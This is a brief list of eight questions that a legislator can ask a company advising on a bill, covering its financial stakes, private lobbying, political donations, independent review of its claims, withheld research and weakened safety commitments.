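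### Questions for a company that offers advice

A legislator can put these questions to any company, including one that opposes regulation:

1. Which clauses of this bill would save or earn you money, which would cost you money, and roughly how much?
2. What changes have you, your executives or your trade associations requested in private, here and in other legislatures?
3. How much have you and your senior executives given to groups that campaign on this issue?
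4. Who outside the company has checked your main factual claim, and who chose and paid them?
5. What could they not see or publish, and would you show it to a reviewer whom we appoint?
6. Have you delayed or decided against publishing any research that bears on this bill?
7. Which of your safety commitments have you weakened, and what would the old version have required you to do?
8. What evidence would lead you to give us the opposite advice?
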